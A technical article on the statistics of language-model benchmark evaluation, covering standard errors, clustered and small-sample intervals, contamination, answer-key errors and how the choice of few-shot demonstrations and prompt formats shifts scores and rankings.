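Model A scores 73% and model B 69%. If they had answered separate sets of 600 questions, the standard error of the four-point gap would combine their individual standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 points:

√(1.8² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.6 points.

The 95% interval for the gap would then run from −1.1 to 9.1 points, so B might be the better model.

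Because they answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract B's mark from A's on each one. The difference is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 36 and 0 on the other 504. Its average is 0.04 and its variance is 96/600 − 0.04² = 0.158, so the standard error is

√(0.158/600) ≈ 1.6 points.

The interval now runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points and excludes zero. This paired comparison is more precise because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the sample happens to include more hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less.

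A paired comparison requires each model's score on every question, which many papers don't publish. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is to use the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which was usually close to the paired standard error of the gap across many benchmarks and pairs of models. Model X's lead over model Y is 1.5 points (71.0% to 69.5%), and by this rule its standard error is about 1.9 points. The lead is smaller than its standard error, so it would be weak evidence even if the demonstrations had no effect on scores.

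If a model samples its answers at random, some of the uncertainty in its score comes from that sampling. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this part. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 questions, Wang reports that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 12 points to reach the usual standard of significance, a paired one needs 8, and a paired one with averaged attempts needs 2 to 4. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second attempt cuts the variance of its score by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

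### Questions that share a passage

These formulas assume that each question is a separate draw, but exams often ask several questions about one map or passage. A model that misreads the map may get them all wrong, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the model's average score from each mark, adds up the results within each passage, and calculates

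√(Σ (passage total)²) / n,

where the sum runs over the passages. If marks within a passage tend to be high or low together, the passage totals are large and the standard error rises. For a comparison of two models, the same formula applies to the differences between their marks.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the related questions share | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
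|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The correction can therefore be trivial or large. An evaluator can estimate it in advance from the correlation ρ between marks on questions with the same source. With m questions per source, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 600 geography questions came from 120 maps with five questions each, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 1.8. The standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.5 points, as if the exam had 333 unrelated questions.

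*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many variants of each grade-school problem by changing details such as the numbers. For a test set of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

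Clustered methods also fail when there are few clusters. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a method similar to Miller's correction, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from a single software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because the variation between projects can't be estimated from one project. Estimating ρ from other questions or from earlier models' results, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly, raised the success rate to between 93% and 98%. The geography evaluator can do the same if earlier models' marks on the exam are available.

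### Very small tests

The 1.96 in the confidence interval comes from the normal distribution, which describes average scores well only when there are enough questions. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The formula fails when a model answers every question correctly, because the standard error is then zero. If the geography exam had 20 questions on rainfall tables and a model got them all right, the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

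Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. For an observed score p on n questions, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand is almost the same. For 70% on all 600 questions, the Wilson interval is 66.2% to 73.5%, nearly the same as the ordinary one, so the choice of interval matters mainly for scores on single topics.

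For small paired or clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian methods gave reliable intervals. Their main simulations favoured these methods by drawing the true accuracies from the distribution the methods assumed. Under other distributions, the Bayesian methods still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

Some widely used tests are very small. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Their tests included two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, with 30 questions, and AMC 2023, with 40. One answer changes the score by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since independent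 answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, many improvements that other papers had claimed for new training methods were no larger than the chance variation between runs of one unchanged model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Averaging reduces the random variation in a model's score on these 30 questions, but they are still a small sample of competition mathematics.

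### How many questions are enough

Researchers can check whether a fixed test set is large enough by drawing new ones. *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024) tests models on games that require an algorithm, such as exploring a network of connected points. Software can generate huge numbers of these games, but the researchers fixed 400 of each kind so that others could repeat the test. They then generated three more sets of the same size and ran two models on all four.

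In one of the network games, Llama2-7B-chat left an average of 59.8% of the network unexplored and Vicuna-7B left 64.4%. Each model's score on every set was within 2.0 points of its average, so Llama2 did better whichever sets were compared. The researchers concluded that 400 cases were sufficient and used only the first set from then on. That decision is reasonable for gaps of this size, but the same variation could reverse the order of two models that were a point or two apart.

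The geography evaluator has no supply of fresh past papers and has to rely on a formula. Miller gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% significance level. With one answer per question, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference between two models' marks on a question. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and detecting a three-point gap takes about 970 questions. Models A and B had a v of about 0.16. With that value, 600 questions can reliably detect a gap of 4.6 points, while a gap of 1.5 points, like the one between X and Y, would need about 5,600.

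The calculation is harder when the evaluator also varies the training examples. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, built their benchmark from episodes, each with its own few training examples and its own test questions. The model trains anew for each episode, so a fixed amount of compute allows either many episodes with few questions each or few episodes with many. The researchers simulated 1,000 evaluations for each possible split, across a range of true accuracies, and recorded how wide the confidence intervals were and how often they contained the true value.

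Reliable confidence intervals required more than 60 episodes, whatever the computing budget. Raising the budget from 36 to 48 hours of processor time narrowed the intervals by 13%, the next 12 hours narrowed them by 9%, and the 12 after that by 7%. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 hours, which was enough for 90 episodes with about 470 test questions each. Every method gets the same episodes, so that researchers can make paired comparisons.

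### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

The longer a test set stays public, the more likely it is that models have trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found direct evidence of such training in few-shot evaluation. The researchers gave base models a prompt with solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model reproduced a typing error from the original. The table shows the percentage of each test set that the models wrote out word for word, and their average scores on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked those questions wrong.

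| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.8 | <0.1 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0 | 5.1 | <0.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 6.9 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is too harsh to give a fair ranking, because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a realistic measure of its programming ability. The method also misses questions that a model memorised but didn't write out. The results do show that some models had much more exposure to the tests than others.

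Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. A model that has memorised a question should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, since one model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the paraphrases. But the 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and their similar exposure to the test questions doesn't guarantee that a model like ERNIE had the same exposure.

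Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did significantly worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Models trained to imitate worked solutions kept their gains across tests, which points to overfitting in the reinforcement-learning models rather than just a harder exam in 2025.

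### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a fixed answer key affect every evaluation that uses it. In *GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Greek exams, experts checked all the questions from unofficial sources and corrected 3.8% of them. A final check of 5% of the questions in each task still found about 2% to be faulty. On the geography exam, 2% would be 12 questions. A model that knew all the right answers would lose two percentage points, while one that guessed would on average lose nothing, so a faulty key narrows the gap between strong and weak models. It can also change rankings, as *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found after correcting part of a benchmark for writing database queries.

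Models' answers can help locate errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the others. The geography evaluator could list the questions on which the best models agree with each other but not with the key, and ask a teacher to solve them without seeing either answer. The teacher should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because otherwise every correction would favour the best models.

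### Private and renewed questions

Keeping some questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them. GreekMMLU reserves 4,948 of its 21,805 questions for a private leaderboard, and *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, keeps its whole test set private and publishes only illustrative examples. Outsiders can't check private questions or their answers, and testing a commercial model through its maker's servers still discloses the questions to that company. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses only one of them.

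A private set can also serve as a check on a public one. The benchmark *GIM* (May 2026) compared 47 model configurations on its public and private questions. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public set. This suggests that the public questions had not leaked into training data by then, though they may later.

Other benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, regularly add new questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that even a recently published question may not be clean, since its content may overlap with older material. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so *FutureBench* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set, adding a new one and reporting the two separately.

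For the geography exam, the new set could be next summer's paper. If it has 40 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 7.2 points, so a model would have to score about 15 points lower than on the past papers before the drop could be distinguished from chance. Even then, the new paper might be harder, so the evaluator would have to check whether other models' scores had fallen as much.

Rewriting old questions gives a more precise test. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same reasoning and have the same answer. Suppose teachers rewrite 100 of the 600 past questions and a model's mark changes on ten of them. Because the comparison is paired, the standard error of the drop is only about 3 points. Rewording can also make questions harder. Xiao and Cheng found that even uncontaminated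 models lost about 21 points on paraphrased HellaSwag questions. A drop is therefore suspicious only if it is clearly larger than other models' drops on the same rewritten questions.

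## Measuring what a single fixed demonstration set hides

The standard error of 1.9 points on a score of 70% accounts for the uncertainty from choosing the 600 questions, but not from choosing the five demonstrations. If another five from the sample test would have given 73%, rerunning the published prompt or using a larger test set will not reveal it. The evaluator has to run other demonstration sets and measure how much the scores vary.

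### The parts of a score

The score of model M with demonstration set S is a sum of five parts:

score = ability(M) + common(S) + specific(M, S) + questions(M) + decoding.

Ability is the model's average score over all the questions and demonstration sets that the evaluator could reasonably have used. The common effect is the amount by which set S raises or lowers every model's score, perhaps because it shows the format unusually clearly. The specific effect is any further change that set S makes to this model's score. The last two parts are the chance variation from which 600 questions were chosen and the random variation between runs of a model that samples its answers.

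With invented figures, the scores of models X and Y might break down like this.

| Part | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 70.2 | 69.9 | 0.3 |
| Common effect of the set | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Specific effect of the set | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| Luck of the questions | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Decoding noise | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score | 71.0 | 69.5 | 1.5 |

The common effect cancels in the difference because both models saw the same set. The specific effects do not cancel, and here they account for 0.9 points of X's 1.5-point lead. An evaluator who does a single run sees only the bottom row.

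Generalizability theory, a method for measuring how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement, makes a similar distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, separates relative error, which can change the ranking of the things being measured, from absolute error, which also includes shifts shared by all of them. A shared shift affects the claim that X scores 71%, but not the claim that X beats Y.

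*Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) used HELM's default of one randomly drawn set of demonstrations per benchmark, and warns that a poor set would affect every model's performance in its results.

Gu and colleagues replaced three of the five OLMES demonstrations, and the resulting shifts in their five models' scores show both kinds of effect.

| Task | Average shift | Range of shifts |
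|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −0.4 | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.5 | −2.6 to +1.6 |
| PIQA | +0.7 | +0.2 to +1.6 |

On ARC-Easy and PIQA, all five models' scores moved in the same direction, which is consistent with an effect common to all the models. On OpenBookQA the scores diverged, so most of the change was specific to individual models. Each task had only one replacement demonstration set, so these results separate common from model-specific effects only roughly.

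Differences in how models respond can be much larger when the evaluator changes the prompt format. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested OPT-175B and an early Anthropic model on OpenBookQA with the same two formats. When the software scored each answer option separately and adjusted for how probable the option was by itself, OPT scored 58.6% and the Anthropic model 55.8%. When the prompt listed all the options together, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%, so OPT went from leading by about 3 points to trailing by about 39.

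Even two versions of one model can react differently to the same demonstrations. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a base model simple sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model got 81% of these final sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ten ordinary datasets was stable throughout training. The result is therefore mainly a reason to avoid demonstrations whose answers form a sequence, and the geography answers (B, D, B, A, C) don't form one.

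### How often a ranking reverses

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, give a formula for the chance that a change in the setup puts the weaker model ahead. Let δ be the true gap between models A and B, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of their scores across demonstration sets, and ρ the correlation between those scores. The variance of the observed gap is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of a reversal is

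Φ(−|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Readers who look up the formula may find it without the first minus sign, in which case it gives the probability of the correct order.

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points across demonstration sets, and the true gap between the models is 2 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 − 6.4) = 1.26 points, and the ranking reverses with probability Φ(−1.58), or about 6%. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 2.83 points and the probability is 24%. The table gives other cases.

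| Correlation | SD of the gap | Reversals, true gap 1.5 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 12% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.19 | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| 0 | 2.83 | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 3.46 | 33% | 28% | 12% |

The correlation depends on how much of the variation is shared by the models. If the model-specific effects are independent, a correlation of 0.8 means that the shared effect accounts for 80% of the variance. One benefit of fixing the set is that its effect cancels when models are compared, but how much it cancels depends on this correlation, which evaluators rarely measure.

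Since nobody knows the true gap, Li, Wu and colleagues plot the reversal probability for a range of possible gaps and report the area under the curve. For positive gaps, that area is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the observed gap, so an evaluator can report the standard deviation instead, which is easier to interpret.

### Eight draws for each model

Li, Wu and colleagues suspected that fixed setups were unfair to some models, so they ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times each on three benchmarks, with different demonstrations in each run. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. A model's best and worst runs differed by as much as 12 points.

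They also measured how models' scores correlated across demonstration sets on HellaSwag and Winogrande. The correlations were fairly low, and the one between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B was clearly negative, so sets that helped one of these models tended to hurt the other. In a test that also varied the option labels and the task description, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models on HellaSwag.

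The paper reports that the best and worst runs differed significantly in every case (p < 0.05). This test finds significance too easily because it compares two runs the researchers picked for being extreme. If all eight sets were equally good, the best and worst would still differ "significantly" about half the time by chance. Six such results, from two models on three benchmarks, would still be unlikely by chance, so the demonstrations probably have some effect, but the individual p-values are weak evidence of its size.

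The test sets were also small, with 100 questions each for Winogrande and HellaSwag and 500 for MMLU-Pro. The paper's analysis of the variance shows why that matters.

### Why per-question sampling lowers the variance

For n runs on m questions, f_i(k) is 1 if the model answers question k correctly in run i and 0 otherwise, and A_i is the score in run i. Li, Wu and colleagues split the variance of the average score into three terms.

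| Term | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | (1/n²m²) × sum of Var(f_i(k)) over all runs and questions | The mark on a question changes with the setup |
| Pairs of questions | (2/n²m²) × sum of Cov(f_i(k), f_i(l)) over all runs and pairs k < l | Questions in one run share a setup, so their marks rise and fall together |
| Pairs of runs | (2/n²) × sum of Cov(A_i, A_j) over all pairs i < j | Different runs have something in common |

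Some invented numbers for the geography exam show how much the second term matters. Suppose that, across demonstration sets, the mark on a typical question has a variance of 0.05 and the average covariance between the marks on two questions is only 0.0003. For one run on 600 questions, the first term is 0.05/600 = 0.00008. The second is about 0.0003, because there are so many pairs of questions. Together they give a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the covariance contributes most of the variance.

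If the evaluator draws a separate demonstration set for each question, the questions no longer share a set, so the covariance vanishes and the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. The paper recommends this method and calls it instance-level randomization. In the paper's version, the evaluator also draws the task description, prompt format and option labels separately for each question, and averages several runs.

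With the same numbers, cutting the test set from 600 questions to 100 makes the first term six times as large and raises the standard deviation for a fixed set from 2.0 to 2.8 points. The average gap between the best and worst of eight runs would then rise from 5.6 points to about 8. Different models' scores would also correlate less. If two models' scores shared 80% of the variance that comes from the second term and none of the rest, they would correlate at about 0.63 on 600 questions but only 0.30 on 100. Eight runs are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. The low correlations in *Instance-level Randomization* are a good reason to doubt that the common effect always dominates, but they probably exaggerate how much the effects of demonstrations differ between models.

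In the paper's experiments, per-question sampling cut the average correlation between questions from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande. The correlation between runs fell less, from 0.213 to 0.161 on HellaSwag and from 0.096 to 0.073 on Winogrande. These figures support the explanation, but they can't be the average correlations the formula needs. With 100 questions and the reported variance of 0.204 per question, a correlation of 0.457 would give HellaSwag scores a standard deviation of 31 points, far more than the 12-point range between the best and worst runs.

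Li, Wu and colleagues then measured how many runs it takes to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points. It took about 6.5 runs when one factor changed between runs but stayed fixed within each run, and about three with their method. Their method varies several parts of the prompt and also samples per question. Varying several parts without per-question sampling also helped, so per-question sampling accounts for only part of the reduction. An exam with 600 questions and a standard deviation of 2 points would already reach that precision with a single fixed set, so the method would help less there.

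### Two designs with different aims

Li, Wu and colleagues recommend drawing separate demonstrations for each question because this reduces variance. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) rejects this method because it may show less variance than someone with only a few examples would meet in practice. The HELM researchers instead repeated the whole evaluation with three different fixed sets of demonstrations.

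Both are right about the variance, but they estimate different things. The two designs have the same expected score, but a single run gives different information under each.

| Quantity | Who needs it | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one particular prompt | Someone who will use that prompt or check a published result | That set on all the questions |
| Average score over possible sets | Someone who wants a measure of ability that does not depend on one draw | Per-question sampling, or the average of many fixed sets |
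| Spread of scores across sets | Someone who will write one prompt and wants to know the risk | Several fixed sets, each on all the questions |

In the invented example, repeating the per-question procedure gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. For a teacher who writes one prompt and uses it all year, the standard deviation is 2.0 points. Using 0.9 as the teacher's risk would understate that risk by more than half, which is the mistake the HELM researchers wanted to prevent.

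Li, Wu and colleagues call the fixed setup biased, and unrealistic because real users write many different prompts. Users as a group do, and per-question sampling estimates their average experience well, but each user still has one prompt at a time. A set drawn at random is not biased in the usual statistical sense, since another draw is as likely to err in the other direction. A set picked for its high score would be biased.

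The choice of quantity also determines whether an ordinary confidence interval is wide enough. For the score with one particular prompt, the usual interval of 3.7 points either way is about right. For the average over all possible sets, it leaves out the 2-point standard deviation from the demonstrations, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 82% of the time. With 6,000 questions, the interval would be much narrower but the standard deviation from the demonstrations would still be 2 points, so coverage would drop to 42%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations, where intervals that ignored variation between prompts became less reliable as the number of questions grew.

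One fixed set is easier to publish, check and run than sets drawn separately for each question. Lower variance is not a reason to prefer it, because an evaluator who draws a separate set for each question and gives it to every model also cancels the common effect, and averages out much of the specific effect. The 0.8-point average shift that Gu and colleagues measured suggests that the loss from using a fixed set may be small when the set follows a sensible published rule. For close comparisons, the evaluator can keep the fixed set for the main score and add a few more sets to measure how much scores vary between sets.

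### What HELM measured and what it does now

HELM's three demonstration sets usually gave similar scores. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst set was below 3 points. For three draws from a normal distribution, a 3-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8, close to the 2-point estimate for newer models. The sets were not entirely random, because the software made sure that those for classification tasks included examples of the most common answers.

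Some tasks were far less stable. On a version of NaturalQuestions that supplies a passage containing the answer, the median gap was 17.3 points. GPT-3's largest model, davinci, scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who used only the first set would have greatly underestimated the model. Three sets can reveal a problem like this, but the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the value estimated from them.

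*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a lighter version of HELM that uses one random draw of demonstrations instead of three. Liang and colleagues accepted that individual results would vary more but hoped that the overall results would remain stable. That hope is reasonable for an average over many tasks. If the effects on nine datasets are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. But averaging does not reduce the variation in the score for a single dataset.

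Stanford CRFM, the university centre that created HELM, gives its current instructions in *Reproducing Leaderboards*. They specify three draws of the demonstrations only for versions of the original benchmark before 0.2.4, and one draw for every other leaderboard listed, including the one for MMLU. HELM itself entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Evaluators who cite HELM as a precedent for a fixed set should therefore specify the version, because later versions omit the repeated draws that the original design included as a check.

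### Spending a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of computing, testing more demonstration sets means testing fewer questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) used HELM's results to compare two designs with the same number of prompts. The first runs every chosen question with all three demonstration sets. The second uses three times as many questions and picks one of the three sets at random for each. The second design gave more reliable results.

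A formula shows why. If the evaluator runs N questions with each of J sets, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ_q²/N + σ_s²/J + σ_qs²/(NJ).

Here σ_q² is the variance between questions, σ_s² the variance between sets, and σ_qs² measures how much the effect of a set differs from one question to the next. With 600 prompts, the geography evaluator could run 200 questions with all three sets or 600 questions with one of the three sets each. Both plans average over three sets, so the error from the demonstrations is about 1.2 points in both. The error from the questions is 3.2 points in the first plan and 1.9 in the second. With only three sets available, the gain that Perlitz and colleagues found must therefore have come largely from the additional questions. They expect a larger gain with more sets.

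This argument no longer applies once every available question has been used. Messing tested several ways of dividing a budget on a pool of 200 MMLU questions, with four wordings of the prompt. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the terms involving the wording for 2.7%. The best plan therefore used new questions first and added other wordings only after using the whole pool. Asking each question three times with the same wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best plan.

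At larger budgets, averaging over wordings roughly halved the error compared with using one wording throughout. The reduction was this large, even though wording accounts for only 2.7% of the variance, because Messing was estimating the score on that pool of questions. Once every question was in use, the choice of questions no longer added error. Averaging over wordings would help much less in estimating how a model would do on other questions.

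Perlitz and colleagues also suggest using less computation on models that are clearly behind. Their method tests each model on 20 examples per task, then moves to 50, 200, 1,000 and the full set only if the model might rank high enough to need a more precise score. This reduced computation by a factor of up to 200 with small changes in rank. HELM later included a tool based on this work, but Stanford CRFM's *get helm rank* runs it with a single demonstration set, so the computation saved isn't used to measure the effect of the demonstrations.

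### Other parts of the prompt

Running more demonstration sets still leaves the rest of the prompt fixed, and the rest of the prompt can affect results more than the choice of demonstrations. The first version of *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust* (2025) reported that changing the prompting method changed the rankings on three of seven HELM benchmarks.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE* (2025), collected 250 million answers to study such changes together. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and varied the wording of the instruction, the labels and order of the answer options, the separators between them, and whether the prompt had demonstrations. The models had one to eight billion parameters. The best format differed between models. For example, OLMoE did best with Greek letters as option labels, but Greek letters ranked third for Mistral.

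Some of the ranges are enormous, with one model scoring between 1% and 99% on HellaSwag depending on the prompt. The design may partly explain this, because one of the option orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that nearly always picked the first option would score near 100% with that order and near 0% with an order that put the correct answer elsewhere.

A standard prompt can also favour a particular model. With the original MMLU instructions, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts in 35 of 57 subjects. If those scores were random draws from a normal distribution, this would happen in about nine subjects. Testing every model with the standard prompt does not remove this advantage, because the prompt may not help other models as much.

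The results also give evaluators a reason to include demonstrations, because five-shot prompts consistently narrowed the range of scores across formats. The range still exceeded 20 points on every dataset in the paper's main comparison. DOVE can't show how much the choice of demonstrations matters, because it compares having none with having five and does not systematically compare different sets of five. Measuring that requires repeated runs like those in the original HELM.

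### A budget for the geography exam

Suppose the evaluator has eight models and can run 12,000 prompts. All 600 questions are already in use, so the evaluator can run the remaining prompts with extra demonstration sets.

1. Before scoring anything, the evaluator continues the published random draw until five sets have passed its conditions, and puts each set in order by the published ordering rule. The set already chosen remains the main one.
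2. All eight models answer the 600 questions with the main set, which takes 4,800 prompts. These are the headline scores.
3. The three highest-scoring models answer the same questions with each of the other four sets, which takes the remaining 7,200 prompts.
4. For each pair of these models, the evaluator calculates the gap with each set, then the average and standard deviation of the five gaps.
5. The evaluator also averages each model's five marks on every question and uses these averages for the paired standard error. The variance of the gaps divided by five, added to the square of this standard error, gives the total variance of the average gap.

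The last step slightly overstates the error because it counts some of the variation in individual marks twice. If the models sample their answers, the evaluator should also repeat some runs with the same demonstration set, as Alturayeif and colleagues did, to measure how much of the spread is decoding noise. In their test with two demonstrations, this noise could explain only about a tenth of the variance between the sets' average scores.

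Suppose that X and Y are among the three models, with these invented scores.

| Demonstration set | Model X | Model Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 71.0% | 69.5% | +1.5 |
| Set 2 | 70.5% | 71.5% | −1.0 |
| Set 3 | 68.5% | 69.0% | −0.5 |
| Set 4 | 69.0% | 67.0% | +2.0 |
| Set 5 | 71.5% | 70.5% | +1.0 |
| Average | 70.1% | 69.5% | +0.6 |

X leads with three demonstration sets and trails with two, and its average lead is less than half its lead with the main set. The lead has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the five sets, so the choice of demonstrations gives the average a standard error of about 0.6 points. All the sets come from one sample test, so this standard error accounts for choosing other demonstrations from that test, but not for using a sample test from another year.

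Chance variation in the test questions is a larger problem. The next table shows the standard error of a single model's average score, in percentage points, assuming that its score has a standard deviation of 2 points across demonstration sets.

| Sets | Prompts per model | Error from demonstrations | Error from questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
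| 5 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few demonstration sets, because every set is tested on the same 600 questions and adding sets doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. This also limits the comparison of X and Y. If the choice of questions gives the gap between them a standard error of about 1.9 points, the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way with one set, 3.8 with five and 3.7 with fifty. X's average lead is 0.6 points, much smaller than any of these margins, so the evaluator needs more questions from past papers to find out which model is better at geography.

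## Recording the setup so that others get the same score

To check model X's score of 71.0% on the geography exam, or to add a third model to the comparison, another evaluator needs the same five demonstrations and the same 600 questions. They also need to know how the software presents these to the model and reads its answers, because both affect the score.

Published ARC-Challenge scores show how much the setup can matter. The table compares scores that Gu and colleagues collected from a Hugging Face leaderboard and the Llama 3 model card (the developer's summary of the model) with their own scores from OLMES.

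| Model | Leaderboard, 25 demonstrations | Llama 3 model card, 25 demonstrations | OLMES, 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The main difference is that the model card's prompts listed lettered options, while the leaderboard used the cloze format, which leaves out the list and scores the text of each option separately. Llama3-8B scored 18.4 points higher with lettered options, but Llama2-7B scored only 0.6 points higher, so the format changes the gaps between models as well as their scores.

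The two sources may also have used different sets of 25 demonstrations, but that probably explains little of the gap. OLMES uses only five hand-picked demonstrations, yet with lettered options its scores for Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B are within 0.7 points of the model card's.

Evaluators still use the cloze format because weaker base models often can't use the letters. OLMES uses it for Llama2-7B. With this format, evaluators also have to choose how to correct for answer length, because a long answer has more tokens than a short one and is usually less probable for that reason alone. Some divide the answer's log probability by its number of characters. Others subtract the log probability that the same answer has when the prompt is only "Answer:". The next table applies both corrections to two options from the contour-line question, with invented probabilities.

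| Option | Log probability after the question | Per character | Log probability after "Answer:" alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of equal height | −6.6 | −0.30 | −12.0 | 5.4 |
| Places in the same time zone | −7.0 | −0.25 | −11.0 | 4.0 |

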